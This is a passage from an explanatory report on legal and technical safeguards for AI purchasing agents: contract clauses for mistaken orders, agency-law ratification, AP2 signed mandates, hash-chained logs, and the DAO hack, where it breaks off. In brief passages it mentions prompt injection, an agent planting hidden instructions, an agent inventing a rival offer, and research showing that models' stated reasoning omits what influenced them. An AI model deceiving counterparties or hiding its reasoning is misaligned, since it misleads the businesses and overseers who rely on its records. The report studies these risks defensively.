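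Another definition depends on whether the parties could reasonably have expected the action, given the kind of system and what they allowed it to do. This could catch mistakes that no written limit covers, but the two companies would probably argue about whether a customer that normally buys 4,000 might suddenly want ten times as many.

The last definition compares the action with the parameters or objectives that the agent's user set. If the buyer set a $10,000 cap, an $80,000 order is unexpected even if the supplier didn't know about the cap. If the cap was $100,000, the buyer could still argue that it had told the agent to restock for one month and that 40,000 batteries went far beyond that objective. This definition is the hardest on the supplier, which cannot see the settings. It also doesn't work on a platform that doesn't let users set parameters or objectives.

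Other clauses in the draft can make the exception less valuable. Each company warrants that its agent's settings match the limits in the contract. Suppose the contract allows 10,000 batteries an order, but an employee of the buyer enters 100,000 in the settings and the agent orders 40,000. Under the contract-based definition, the order is unexpected and need not bind the buyer. But the buyer has also broken its warranty, so the supplier could claim compensation.

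The contract can also list which agents the companies may use. Under one version of the clause, a company that uses an unlisted agent must cover the other side's losses and may lose the exception. If the list names a particular version of the software, a buyer whose agent updates overnight might lose its right to disown a bad order.

### The battery order under four clauses

The draft has four options for what happens after an unexpected outcome. Suppose the agent places the order at 2 a.m., staff find it at 9 a.m., and the company emails the supplier at 11 a.m. to reject it. The last column of the table covers the case where nobody writes to the supplier for a week. The order counts as unexpected in both cases.

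| Option | At nine, before any notice | At noon, after the email | After a week of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: automatic release | Company not bound | Not bound | Not bound |
| B: objection and joint review | Bound | Bound, unless the supplier has agreed to release it | Bound |
| C: release with notice, or express acceptance | Not bound, but may accept | Not bound | Unclear |
| D: release lost if notice is late | Not bound for now | Not bound, if the email was prompt | Bound |

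Automatic release protects the company most but leaves the supplier with the least information. The company doesn't have to tell anyone that it isn't bound, so the supplier might find out only when it tries to deliver.

Joint review releases the company from an order only if the supplier agrees. The company must object promptly, and the two sides then look at what the agent did and "may determine" that the order should not bind the buyer. The supplier might agree in order to keep a good customer, but it has little reason to if it has sold 40,000 batteries at a good price to a buyer it never expects to see again. The draft provides no arbitrator for a deadlock. Objecting is slightly easier under this option, because the test depends only on what the agent's user could reasonably have expected, while the general definition covers both parties' expectations.

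Option C lets the company reject the order at eleven, or accept it if it finds a use for the batteries. In either case it must notify the supplier promptly. The draft does not state what happens if the company does neither. One sentence releases the company from the order and the next requires notice, without making the release depend on it. The supplier would argue that a company that gives no notice gets no release. The company could reply that option D expressly cancels the release if notice is late, which would be unnecessary if silence already had that effect. The company's reading seems better, though it might still owe something for failing to give notice. Companies that choose option C should add a sentence to settle this.

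Under option D, a supplier that has heard nothing after a week can treat the order as binding. This makes it the easiest of the three release options for a supplier to accept, though the supplier still isn't compensated for a lorry it booked before the email arrived.

All four options affect only the two companies. If the supplier's agent ordered materials from a manufacturer at 2:01 a.m., the supplier still has to pay for them even if the battery order is no longer binding.

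### How soon is prompt, and who has to prove the mistake?

The draft does not define "prompt" or specify when the notice period starts. The email at eleven came nine hours after the order but only two hours after anyone saw it. If the period starts with the order, a company whose agent trades at night needs either night staff or software that can send the notice. If it starts at discovery, a company that rarely checks its orders gets more time than a careful one. A court might compromise by asking when a reasonably careful company would have looked.

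The answer could also depend on the supplier's shipping schedule, since a two-hour delay matters far more to a supplier that ships every morning at ten than to one that ships only on Thursdays. The companies could avoid the argument by agreeing that the buyer may reject an order until noon on the next working day, and that the supplier will not ship before then. Orders would take somewhat longer, but both companies would know when an order became firm.

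There is no rule on the burden of proof either. A court would probably expect the company to prove that the order was unexpected, because the company is trying to get out of the deal and has the agent's logs. With a written limit of 10,000, this is quick to prove. If the test is the agent's own settings, the company has to show what they were at 2 a.m. and that nobody lowered the cap after finding the order at nine.

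The company may also have to show why the order went wrong. An agent that misread a spreadsheet departed from its objective. But if an employee typed 40,000 into the agent's instructions, the agent did what its user told it to do, and the company would struggle to call the result unexpected under the settings-based definition.

### Ratification in agency law

Option C's right to accept an unexpected order resembles ratification. Without such a clause, a company that wants to keep an unauthorised deal has to rely on agency law, assuming a court applies it to software. The fullest American statement of that law is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of court-made rules by the American Law Institute, whose members are judges, lawyers and academics. The Restatement isn't a statute, but courts use it. The Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018) describes a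 federal appeals court applying it as the federal common law of agency.

Ratification is retroactive under the Restatement too. If the company ratifies the battery order at 9:05, the contract is treated as made at 2 a.m., so a discount that expired at 3 a.m. still applies.

Whether a company has to tell anyone that it is ratifying a deal depends on the country. DeMott's *Ratification* compares the Restatement, for which she was the reporter, with the law of other countries. In the United States, England and France, a principal can ratify without informing either the agent or the other side. German law requires the principal to tell one of the two, and Dutch law requires it to tell the other side. Where no notice is required, an internal message such as "we'll keep these" might be enough to bind the company, but the supplier could prove the ratification only by obtaining the company's records.

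A company cannot ratify only part of a deal. *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs* (Kleinberger, 2011) gives the example of a car sold without the owner's authority and with a promised 90-day warranty, where the owner cannot take the money and refuse the warranty. Likewise, the company cannot ratify 4,000 of the 40,000 batteries. If it writes "we accept the order, but please send only 4,000", a court has to decide what it meant. If it meant to accept the order and was trying to change the terms, it has bought all 40,000. If it meant to buy 4,000 or nothing, it has ratified nothing, and there is no contract unless the supplier agrees to the smaller order.

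The rule covers a single transaction, so the parties could disagree about how it applies if the agent split its purchase. A company whose agent placed eight orders for 5,000 might try to ratify one and reject the other seven. The supplier could reply that it had priced them as a single sale.

### Deadlines for ratifying

The Restatement sets no fixed period, but it bars ratification once events have made it unfair to the other side. Kleinberger describes three such situations:

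- The supplier says that it is withdrawing before the company ratifies.
- Circumstances change so much that holding the supplier to the deal would be unfair. The textbook example is a house that burns down the day after someone acting for the owner without authority agrees to sell it. The buyer doesn't have to take the ruins.
- The supplier learns that the agent had no authority and makes other arrangements, such as selling the batteries to someone else, before it hears that the company has ratified.

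Other countries balance the two sides' interests differently. DeMott reports that English law gives the supplier no right to withdraw, because a later ratification takes effect from the date of the original deal, before the withdrawal. In Germany, the supplier can demand an answer, and if the company does not reply within two weeks, it is treated as having refused. An earlier version of the Principles of European Contract Law, a set of model rules, treated a principal's failure to answer such a demand in time as ratification, but a later version treated it as refusal.

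Options C and D of the model terms differ on whether a company's silence binds it, and neither answer suits everyone. An order that nobody notices becomes final if silence binds the company, but if silence releases it, the supplier may have to keep 40,000 batteries in the warehouse until it is sure nobody wants them. The supplier has a stronger case for treating silence as binding when it has asked the company directly, because the company then has a specific reason to look.

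### Ratifying by silence or by using the batteries

Even without a demand from the supplier, silence can amount to ratification if the company knows about the deal and anyone in its position would speak up. In one of Kleinberger's examples, a janitor with no authority offers a man a job as resident manager of an apartment complex. The landlord learns of the offer and knows the man is about to leave his current job to take it, but says nothing. The man resigns, and the landlord has ratified the offer. A company is in much the same position if it reads the supplier's email about turning away another customer to fill the order and doesn't reply.

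A company may also ratify a deal by keeping its benefits. Harris's *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court* examines fifteen of the court's cases and concludes that a principal who knows the material facts may ratify a deal by approving it, trying to take advantage of it, or waiting too long to object. If a company knows that its agent had no authority to order 40,000 batteries and starts using them anyway, it will probably have to pay for all 40,000.

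If the company uses the batteries without knowing that the order was unauthorised, it owes much less. In *Martin v. Hickman* (Arkansas Supreme Court, 1897), an agent exceeded its authority in buying some property, and the principal found out only after reselling it. The court held that the principal had not ratified the purchase by receiving the property and profiting from it. If the factory uses 6,000 of the delivered batteries before anyone realises the mistake, then on Kleinberger's account the supplier could recover their value, about $12,000, but could not make the company pay $80,000.

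A principal can also recover a loss from another source without ratifying the deal that caused it. DeMott describes a Colorado case in which a lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and disappeared with the money. A fund that protects clients from dishonest lawyers later paid the client $25,000. The insurer that had paid the settlement argued that the client had ratified it by taking the fund's money, but the appeals court held that this was not clear without further investigation, because the fund's paperwork had not mentioned ratification. A company that claims on its insurance for a mistaken order could similarly argue that its claim did not ratify the order.

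### What the manager had seen at 9:05

A ratification generally binds a principal only if the principal knew the material facts. Suppose a manager approves an agent's battery order at 9:05 by typing "fine, go ahead", and by noon the price has dropped from $2 to $1.50. The company now wants to get out of the deal and argues that the manager's screen showed the product, the usual supplier and the price, but not the quantity. If that is true, the manager did not know a material fact, and the approval generally would not bind the company.

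The Restatement's second edition allowed a principal to undo a ratification it had made in ignorance. The third edition and many courts treat knowledge as a condition of ratification. Kleinberger points out that this shifts the burden of proof, so the supplier, which wants to enforce the deal, would now have to show what the manager knew. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, requires a conscious decision made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events".

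The best evidence of what the manager knew is in the company's approval tool. A log with only the time and the words "fine, go ahead" shows that somebody approved something. To settle the dispute, the log would also have to preserve what was on the screen, including any summary the agent wrote of the deal. If the summary left out the quantity, the company has a good defence. If the screen showed "40,000" next to the price, the supplier should win.

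The Restatement limits the advantage a company might gain by showing its managers as little as possible. A court may hold a principal to a ratification if the principal knew enough that a reasonable person would have investigated further, but ratified anyway. A manager who sees a total of $80,000 for a product that normally costs $8,000 a month can't safely approve the order without checking the details. And once the supplier has learned of the approval and relied on it to its detriment, the manager's ignorance no longer matters.

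Which facts count as material is less clear. The second edition excluded facts about whether a deal was good value. Kleinberger's example is a company that ratifies a sale of frozen orange juice without knowing that pests have just destroyed much of the South American supply. Under the third edition, a fact is material if it is relevant to the principal's consent, which might include the pests. This test also makes it hard to exclude facts about how the deal came about. If the supplier's agent had planted a hidden instruction in its messages, the manager would surely have wanted to know. But a screen showing the quantity and price would not reveal the instruction, so the company would need the full exchange of messages to prove its case.

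Option C of the model terms has no such requirement. It requires only prompt notice that the company accepts the order. A manager who sent that notice knowing only some of the facts might be unable to withdraw the acceptance, unless the law governing the contract allowed it.

### Agents that have lost their authority

A company that wants to stop its agent from buying anything else can revoke the agent's authority at any time, but this does not immediately protect it from the agent's later deals. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), ending an agent's actual authority does not by itself end its apparent authority, which lasts as long as the other side can still reasonably believe the agent is authorised.

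Kleinberger illustrates this with a landlord who fires a building manager and writes to tell the tenants. The next morning, before the letter arrives, a tenant pays the rent to the former manager. The payment counts because the tenant had no reason to think the manager had been fired, so the landlord has to recover the money.

Revoking a purchasing agent's authority may not stop all the work it started. The agent may run on another firm's servers, or may have passed part of its task to a second agent that is still working. Suppose the company revokes the authority at 9:10, and at 9:20 the second agent orders 5,000 batteries in the company's name from a regular supplier. If that supplier has filled similar orders for a year and hasn't heard about the revocation, the company will probably have to pay. The supplier might be expected to check first if the order were much larger or came after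 months without contact.

A company can also create apparent authority by failing to check its records. Kleinberger discusses a case in which Francis Azur's assistant, who also checked his credit card statements, used a card to steal more than $1 million from him over seven years. The court held that the steady payment of the bills had reasonably led the bank to believe that Azur had authorised the charges, since a prudent business person would have looked at the statements occasionally. A company that pays for three oversized orders without question may therefore struggle to convince the supplier, or a court, that its agent had no authority to place a fourth.

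Telling the supplier directly works better. In another of Kleinberger's cases, a building contractor's president wrote to a supplier denying that the company owed it money. The supplier then got a vice president to sign a guarantee of the same debt. The court refused to enforce the guarantee because the letter should have prompted the supplier to ask whether anyone else at the company could overrule its president. A company with 300 suppliers may struggle to notify them all before its agent places orders, particularly if the suppliers' own agents accept orders within seconds but a person doesn't open the email until hours later.

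### A register that suppliers' systems could check

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a system called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would use a shared, independent legal register. Each agent's entry would be tied to the person or company responsible for it. Machine-readable contracts and other legal documents would set out what the agent may do, and software would check them whenever the agent acts. Organisations would admit only registered agents.

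The proposal calls revocation "the legal kill switch". If suppliers' systems checked the register before accepting an order, the company could revoke its agent's authority once, at 9:10, and all of those systems would reject the order at 9:20. This would also help the company legally, because a supplier whose own system shows that an agent has lost its authority can hardly claim it reasonably believed otherwise.

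The benefit depends on how many companies join. A supplier outside the system won't learn that a company has revoked its agent's authority, and Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among its limits. They also leave open who would govern the register and haven't yet tested the design empirically. If the register went offline for an hour, suppliers would have to either refuse every order or accept orders from agents that might have lost their authority.

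If a company can revoke its agents quickly, someone who stole its credentials could revoke them all and stop its purchasing from every supplier at once. The system would also need a rule for close timing, such as when a supplier checks the register one second before a revocation and accepts the order one second after it.

Blycha and colleagues argue that infrastructure of this kind is a precondition for any economy that includes both people and autonomous machines. That claim seems too strong for revocation. Two companies with a framework agreement could agree that a revocation takes effect when the supplier's system receives it directly from the buyer's. A public register would be more useful between companies that have never dealt with each other, because they have no agreement and no reason to trust each other's messages.

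### Consumers' digital assistants

In May 2025, the European Law Institute published *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, a set of proposals to legislators covering consumers whose software shops for them. Two of the articles cover preventing a deal or getting out of one, according to the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025).

Article 6 requires the firm that supplies the assistant to build in a step at which the consumer confirms a deal or can object to it, or else to let the consumer opt out entirely. Suppose someone asks an assistant to buy one coffee machine, and it is about to buy three. If it has to ask for confirmation, the person can stop the mistake before any money is spent by reading the question. But someone who is asleep or on a plane may not stop it in time if the purchase goes ahead unless they object.

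Article 22 covers mistakes that get through by limiting how far the law attributes an assistant's actions to the consumer when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. The shop would then bear some of the risk of software that it neither chose nor controlled. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, questioned at the webinar whether this was fair to traders. Because many offices buy three coffee machines at once, a shop that receives such an order cannot know that the customer asked the assistant for only one.

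Tang also thought some of the liability rules might be too heavy for firms that supply assistants. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission warned that parts of the rules could go too far and hold back innovation.

The Institute now plans contract terms for consumers too. Two companies can bargain over which of the four options to adopt, but a shopper normally has to accept the shop's or platform's terms. The drafters therefore expect to adjust the business terms to fit the law on unfair consumer contracts. Joint review is an obvious candidate for change, since it would let the shop decide whether a customer can return two of the three machines.

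## Signed records of what a person authorised and what the agents agreed

If a customer's signed instructions came with an order for three coffee machines, the shop could tell that the customer wanted only one. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of technical rules for sending such instructions with an agent's purchase. Google announced it in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

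AP2 calls the signed instructions "mandates". A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers how the agent may pay, and goes to the firms that handle the payment.

### Signatures and hashes

A digital signature relies on a pair of large numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and shares the public key. Software combines the private key with a document to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that exact document. If someone later changes "1 coffee machine" to "3 coffee machines", the check fails. The check does not show whether the signer read the document, or whether a thief used the key.

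A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change almost certainly gives a different one. Calculating a hash from a text is easy, but the only practical way to recover the text from its hash is to guess texts and check whether their hashes match. A hash therefore lets one document refer unmistakably to another. If an authorisation to pay $199 contains the hash of a particular order, nobody can use it to pay for a different order.

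### What the person and the merchant sign

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* uses the example of a pair of gold trainers that costs $199. If the buyer is present, the purchase goes like this:

1. The agent puts together an order with the merchant, and the merchant signs it. In the example, the signed order includes the price and a 30-day return policy.
2. The agent drafts the two mandates, both of which contain the order's hash.
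3. A "trusted surface" shows the mandates to the buyer, who approves them, for example with a face scan. This is a screen run by conventional software, because a language model might misdescribe the order. The software then signs the mandates.
4. A digital wallet, or whichever firm holds the card details, checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token for this purchase.
5. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the order it signed, and its payment processor checks the Payment Mandate. Each returns a signed receipt.

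In step 3, AP2 also allows the company that provides the agent to collect the buyer's consent on its own screen and sign with its own key instead of the buyer's. This is simpler to set up, but if the buyer later denies approving the order, the main evidence comes from a company that may be at fault.

A buyer who will be away signs "open" mandates in advance. These set limits, such as which shops the agent may use, what and how many it may buy, and how much it may spend. They also contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. When the agent finds a suitable order, the merchant signs the order as before. The agent then signs "closed" mandates for that order and adds the hashes of the open ones. The merchant and the payment firms check that the purchase is within the buyer's limits. In the example, the open mandates allow one pair of trainers for up to $200 and expire after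 an hour.

A merchant that is unsure what the buyer wants can require the buyer to come back and confirm. This is a useful safeguard, but the delay may mean that an item such as a concert ticket sells out before the buyer confirms.

### The battery order under a signed mandate

AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on the mandate's limits to contain the damage. If a company signs a mandate for 4,000 batteries, the merchant has to reject an order for any other quantity. This protects the company well, but it also blocks some sensible orders. If the merchant sells batteries only in cases of 600, the agent can't buy seven cases, because that would be 4,200.

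If the company had signed only a spending limit of $100,000, the order for 40,000 batteries would pass every check. It would also pass if the agent had misread the spreadsheet before drafting the mandate and a manager had approved "40,000" without noticing the error. The supplier would then hold signed evidence that the company authorised the mistaken quantity.

An agent could also try to use one mandate twice. AP2 forbids an agent from resubmitting an open mandate unless it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. An agent under an attacker's control might ignore this rule, so wallets and card networks may reject duplicates, but the protocol does not require them to. A merchant could not easily catch the reuse on its own, because it would not see the order the agent had placed with another shop.

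### How a dispute would use the mandates

Suppose the customer who received three coffee machines complains to the bank. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the reviewer first recalculates the hashes to confirm that the order, mandates and receipts belong together. The reviewer then verifies the signatures and checks whether the order stayed within the customer's limits.

If the mandate allows one machine and the order lists three, the shop should have rejected the order. If both list three, the customer has a weak case against the shop, and would have to argue that the screen was misleading or that someone else approved the purchase. If both list one, the shop may have packed the order wrongly, but the mandates can't show what was in the box.

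In all of these cases, AP2 supplies evidence, and the card networks set the rules on who pays. AP2 does not specify how long anyone must keep the records or how a reviewer obtains them. The bank may have the Payment Mandate, which shows the amount and the shop, but the list of goods is in the Checkout Mandate, which the agent and the shop hold. The bank would have to ask one of them for it, and either may have a reason to delay. AP2's designers say an automatic way to request the Checkout Mandate would be very useful, but they have not specified one.

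### Who maintains AP2 and who uses it

PPC Land reports that on 28 April 2026 Google released version 0.2 of the protocol, which added purchases in the buyer's absence. Google also gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets standards for logging in without passwords, and two of the association's working groups are continuing the work. Nawrocki (2026) points out in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that the gift also helps Google stay deeply involved in the field.

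The support of 60 firms shows interest in AP2, but not how many purchases it handles. The sample programs in its documentation use imitation payment companies, and the documentation describes people fully delegating purchases to agents as still in "the near future". There is therefore very little evidence on how well mandates work in real disputes.

Mastercard has its own scheme, Verifiable Intent, which it also gave to the FIDO Alliance. It links a customer to a cryptographic key, often through the customer's phone, and records what the customer authorised in a form that merchants, card networks and banks can check for themselves. AP2 also sets out how the agent, merchant and wallet pass on the customer's consent during a purchase, whereas Verifiable Intent concentrates on proving that consent and can work with other protocols. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer,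 presents the two as complementary. Mastercard developed its scheme with Google, so the two are not really competitors.

Merchants may still have to support several systems. PYMNTS expects that no single protocol will win (*The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, 2026). Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are trying to make their protocols work together (McConvey, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026). EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for payment cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework. The framework would give the firms involved in a card payment access to information about what the consumer authorised (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026).

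### Detecting a changed offer

AP2's mandates record the order the agents settle on, but not the haggling that led to it. A hash chain, the technique blockchains use, can protect a log of the haggling. Each entry's hash covers the new message and the previous entry's hash, so changing one message changes its entry's hash and every hash after it.

A toy hash can be worked out by hand. Each entry's hash is the last two digits of the sum of its price in cents and three times the previous hash, which is set to zero for the first entry. Suppose two agents negotiate the price of 4,000 batteries, and the buyer's purchasing manager later changes the supplier's asking price in the log from $2.14 to $2.64. The buyer's agent now seems to have saved the company $2,560 instead of $560.

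| Entry | Message | Calculation | Hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buyer offers $1.82 | 182 + 0 = 182 | 82 | 82 |
| 2 | Supplier asks for $2.14 | 214 + 246 = 460 | 60 | 10 |
| 3 | Buyer offers $2.00 | 200 + 180 = 380 | 80 | 30 |
| 4 | Supplier accepts $2.00 | 200 + 240 = 440 | 40 | 90 |

An auditor who knows that the last hash was 40 can recalculate the chain, get 90, and conclude that somebody has changed the log. If a copy of the original hashes exists, the auditor can then compare the two sets one by one and find that they first differ at entry 2.

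The toy hash has only 100 possible values, so a changed message can easily produce the same hash. If the manager had changed the price to $3.14, the second hash would still have been 60 and the auditor would not have noticed the change. By default, AP2 uses a hash function called SHA-256, which has about 10^77 possible values and covers the whole message.

Even a strong hash does not help if the manager controls the only copy of the log, because the manager can change the price and recalculate every later hash to produce a consistent chain. Someone else therefore has to hold at least the final hash. The agents could also include the latest hash in each message before signing it. The supplier's signed acceptance would then contain the number 80, and the manager could not alter the earlier messages without forging the supplier's signature.

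A hash chain cannot reveal a message that nobody logged. If a salesperson phoned the manager during the negotiation and promised free delivery, the chain would look complete without the call. Somebody could also delete the newest entries. If someone deleted a fifth message that cancelled the deal, the first four would still fit together, and only a person who had kept that message or its hash could tell that it was missing.

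The chain also preserves any false statements the agents make. The supplier's agent might write that another customer has offered $2.10, when no such customer exists. The signature proves that the agent made the claim, which would help the buyer in a dispute over misrepresentation, but the buyer would need other evidence that the claim was false.

### What a reviewer needs from the log

A useful log contains much more than the messages. The table shows which dispute over the order for 40,000 batteries each kind of record could settle, and how much of that record AP2's mandates contain.

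| Record | Dispute it could settle | In AP2's mandates? |
|---|---|---|
| Authority and limits in force | Was the agent allowed to buy 40,000? | Yes, if the company signed limits in advance |
| Model version and instructions | Did the agent make the mistake, or did an employee type an extra zero? | No |
| Offers and refusals | Who first suggested 40,000, and did the agent reveal its maximum price? | No |
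| Information relied on | Was the stock spreadsheet wrong, or did the agent misread it? | No |
| Final terms | What did the supplier promise about price, delivery and returns? | Yes, in the order the supplier signed |
| Times | Did the agent accept before or after the company lowered its limit? | Partly; receipts must carry a time, but it is optional in mandates |
| Identities | Which company is bound, and was this its agent? | Yes, through the signatures |

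The mandates are most useful for deciding whether the company has to pay and least useful for explaining how the mistake happened. This suits a card network, which mainly has to decide who bears a loss. A company that wants to stop its agent from repeating the mistake needs the information in the middle rows, most of which it already has because it runs the agent.

The information the agent relied on is the easiest item to lose. If staff update a stock spreadsheet every day, the version the agent read at 2 a.m. may no longer exist by the time anyone investigates. The company should save a copy of that version with the order, because a link to the live file would show only its current contents.

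Timestamps are useful only if the two companies' clocks agree. When one agent passes work to another, the company may need to record separately which of them had its authority, because AP2 does not yet specify how an agent can hand its mandate to another.

### Keeping the record private

A complete log would be very useful to the other side, because it might contain the company's maximum price, its stock levels and the names of rival suppliers. AP2 limits what the other side sees through "selective disclosure". The open mandate contains a hash of each permitted shop's name instead of the name itself, and the agent reveals only the name of the shop it is buying from. That shop can check that it is on the list without seeing which competitors are on it.

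A plain hash would not hide a short text, because the text is easy to guess. Someone who has the hash of a price under $10 can calculate the hashes of all 999 possible prices and look for a match. AP2 therefore requires software to add random characters before hashing. To let someone check the hash, the agent reveals these characters along with the text.

Spending limits can still reach people who could exploit them. AP2 sends the limit to the payment firms, but it also allows a merchant to act as its own payment processor. Such a merchant might learn that the buyer of the $199 trainers had been willing to pay $200. It would learn this too late to raise the price of that pair, but it could keep the figure and use it the next time the customer's agent made a purchase.

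Two companies can keep most of their records private by storing their own full logs and exchanging only hashes. In a dispute, each produces the relevant entries, and the other checks them against the hashes it holds. But a hash cannot be turned back into a message, so if a supplier has deleted an embarrassing entry, the buyer can prove that the entry existed but not what it contained. The companies should agree in advance how long to keep the full text, and what a tribunal may assume if one of them can't produce it.

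The record is safer if both sides keep the messages they exchanged. If the copies match and both sides signed them, neither can easily deny what it wrote. A shared log is less reassuring to outsiders, because two companies can write and sign a false one together to deceive a tax inspector. Lodging the log's final hash with an independent body would at least stop them from inventing the log after the inspector contacts them.

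### The Legal Context Protocol

Both sides may agree on what the agents wrote but disagree about which standard terms apply to the deal. Suppose the agent orders the batteries one morning, when the supplier's website gives buyers 48 hours to cancel. Later that morning, the supplier shortens the period to six hours. The buyer tries to cancel in the afternoon, and each side points to a different version of the page.

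The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that resolves disputes, launched a standard for such cases in June 2026 with Integra Ledger, a blockchain company. The association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes how it works. Before committing to a deal, the agent retrieves the terms and checks them against the hash the seller quoted. If the agent goes ahead, the hash is stored with the payment and each side keeps a copy of the terms. Later, anyone can hash a copy and compare the result with the stored hash. In the battery example, only the 48-hour version would match.

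The terms can also specify which country's law applies and how the parties will settle disputes. Google, IBM and several blockchain organisations are among the founding contributors. The association would presumably benefit if more companies chose arbitration, but anyone may use the standard for free, and the association plans to hand control of it to a neutral foundation.

PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) reports that the protocol halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. But the association itself says the protocol "does not sit in the payment path, slow a deal, or block it," so a company that wants a person to approve large orders should not rely on the protocol for this.

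The association also says that the protocol shows which terms governed the deal but does not make them enforceable. Its podcast episode *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* adds that the protocol does not fix model mistakes or settle questions about an agent's authority. The protocol could prove that the buyer had 48 hours to cancel the order for 40,000 batteries, which is valuable if someone notices the order in time, but it could not show why the agent placed it.

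### Why the agent did it

Many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a company could add this reasoning to the log. An agent might write, "Stock is low and there is a discount on large orders, so I will buy 40,000." A signature and a hash would then prove that the agent wrote this sentence, but the discount may have had nothing to do with the order.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions, some with a hint about the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may mention such influences more often, and a multiple-choice quiz is very different from a negotiation. But a discount or a planted instruction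 could influence a purchasing agent in much the same way as a hint.

Asking the agent to explain itself afterward may be even less reliable. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described the school method of carrying the one.

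Stated reasoning is still worth keeping because staff can test it. If the agent recorded a discount as its reason for ordering 40,000 batteries, they can remove the discount from the saved inputs and run the agent again twenty times. If it still usually orders 40,000, the discount was probably not the reason. Staff need the original model version, instructions and spreadsheet to run this test, and they should not wait too long, because the model's provider may withdraw that version.

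The messages themselves have a similar limitation, since agents' messages may carry more than a human reader can see in them.

An agent's recorded reasoning may also omit something that affected its decision. Under a rule like article 8 of the UN model law, the buyer might escape the order if the supplier knew, or should have known, that it was a mistake. The supplier could point out that its agent's reasoning, recorded with an intact hash chain, never mentions the unusual quantity. That would be weak evidence that the quantity did not affect the agent's decision, because the models that Chen and colleagues tested usually did not mention the hints that had changed their answers.

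## The DAO and agreements that carry themselves out in code

Signed records can help a company prove that its agent's order was a mistake, but by the time anyone reads them, a program may already have paid the supplier. A smart contract is a program that automatically carries out all or part of an agreement. Say the battery buyer puts $80,000 into a smart contract that pays the supplier as soon as the carrier's system reports a delivery. The supplier no longer has to worry about late payment. But if the agent ordered 40,000 batteries when the buyer needed 4,000, the program still pays the full $80,000, because nobody wrote a step to check the order against the buyer's needs.

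Many smart contracts run on Ethereum, a public blockchain with its own currency, ether. Thousands of computers each keep a copy of the ledger and update it by the same rules, so no bank or official can cancel a payment. Nobody can change or stop a smart contract either, unless its author built in a way to do so. In 2016, a flaw in one smart contract led most of Ethereum's users to change the ledger itself.

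### How someone drained 3.6 million ether

The DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation", was an investment fund that ran on a smart contract. Investors contributed ether, received tokens and voted on what to fund. bad.technology's *The DAO Hack* reports that 11,000 investors put in 12.7 million ether, then worth about $150 million and 14% of all ether in existence.

An investor who wanted to leave could use a function called "split" to move their share to a new fund, a "child DAO". The function worked in this order:

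1. It looked up the investor's balance and sent the matching amount of ether to the child DAO.
2. It sent the investor any reward due.
3. It set the investor's balance to zero.

On Ethereum, a program can send a payment to another program, which can act on it before the paying program reaches its next step. The attacker's program received the payment in step 2 and called the split function again. The DAO had not yet reached step 3, so the balance was unchanged and the DAO sent the same amount to the child DAO again. With a balance of 10 ether, thirty rounds would move 300 ether.

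According to WithSecure Labs (2016), Stephan Tual, one of The DAO's creators, wrote on 12 June 2016 that a similar framework had a bug of this kind but that The DAO was not at risk. Five days later, the attacker took 3.6 million ether in a few hours. It was worth about $53 million and made up more than a quarter of the fund.

The attacker could not spend the ether yet, because nobody could withdraw ether from a new child DAO during its opening period. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, told users the same day, in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016), that the attacker would have to wait about 27 days. Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, told Bitcoin Magazine (2016) that the delay would give people time to decide what to do.

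### Thirty-three days to a refund

Although the DAO's code gave people time, it did not let anyone take the ether back. People could do that only by changing Ethereum's own rules. SiliconANGLE (2016) noted that this would take a substantial number of miners, whose computers then added new transactions to the ledger.

Programmers call such a change a fork. In a soft fork, miners agree to refuse some transactions that the old rules allow. A hard fork writes something into the ledger that the old software rejects, so anyone who does not update ends up with a separate ledger.

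Buterin first proposed a soft fork that would block any transaction taking ether out of The DAO or its children. This would have frozen the attacker's ether without returning it. According to Hacking Distributed (2016), a computer science blog, a group of friendly hackers used the same flaw while users debated the proposal. They moved the rest of the fund, originally worth about $100 million, into a fund of their own before the attacker could take it.

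The soft fork was due to start on 30 June, but two days earlier developers announced a flaw in it. Miners had to run a transaction to find out whether it touched the frozen ether, and if it did, they had to reject it without collecting a fee. Anyone could therefore have made miners do large amounts of useless work without paying a fee, crowding out ordinary payments. Lange (2016) rated both the likelihood and the severity of the problem as high in *Security Alert*, and the soft fork did not go ahead.

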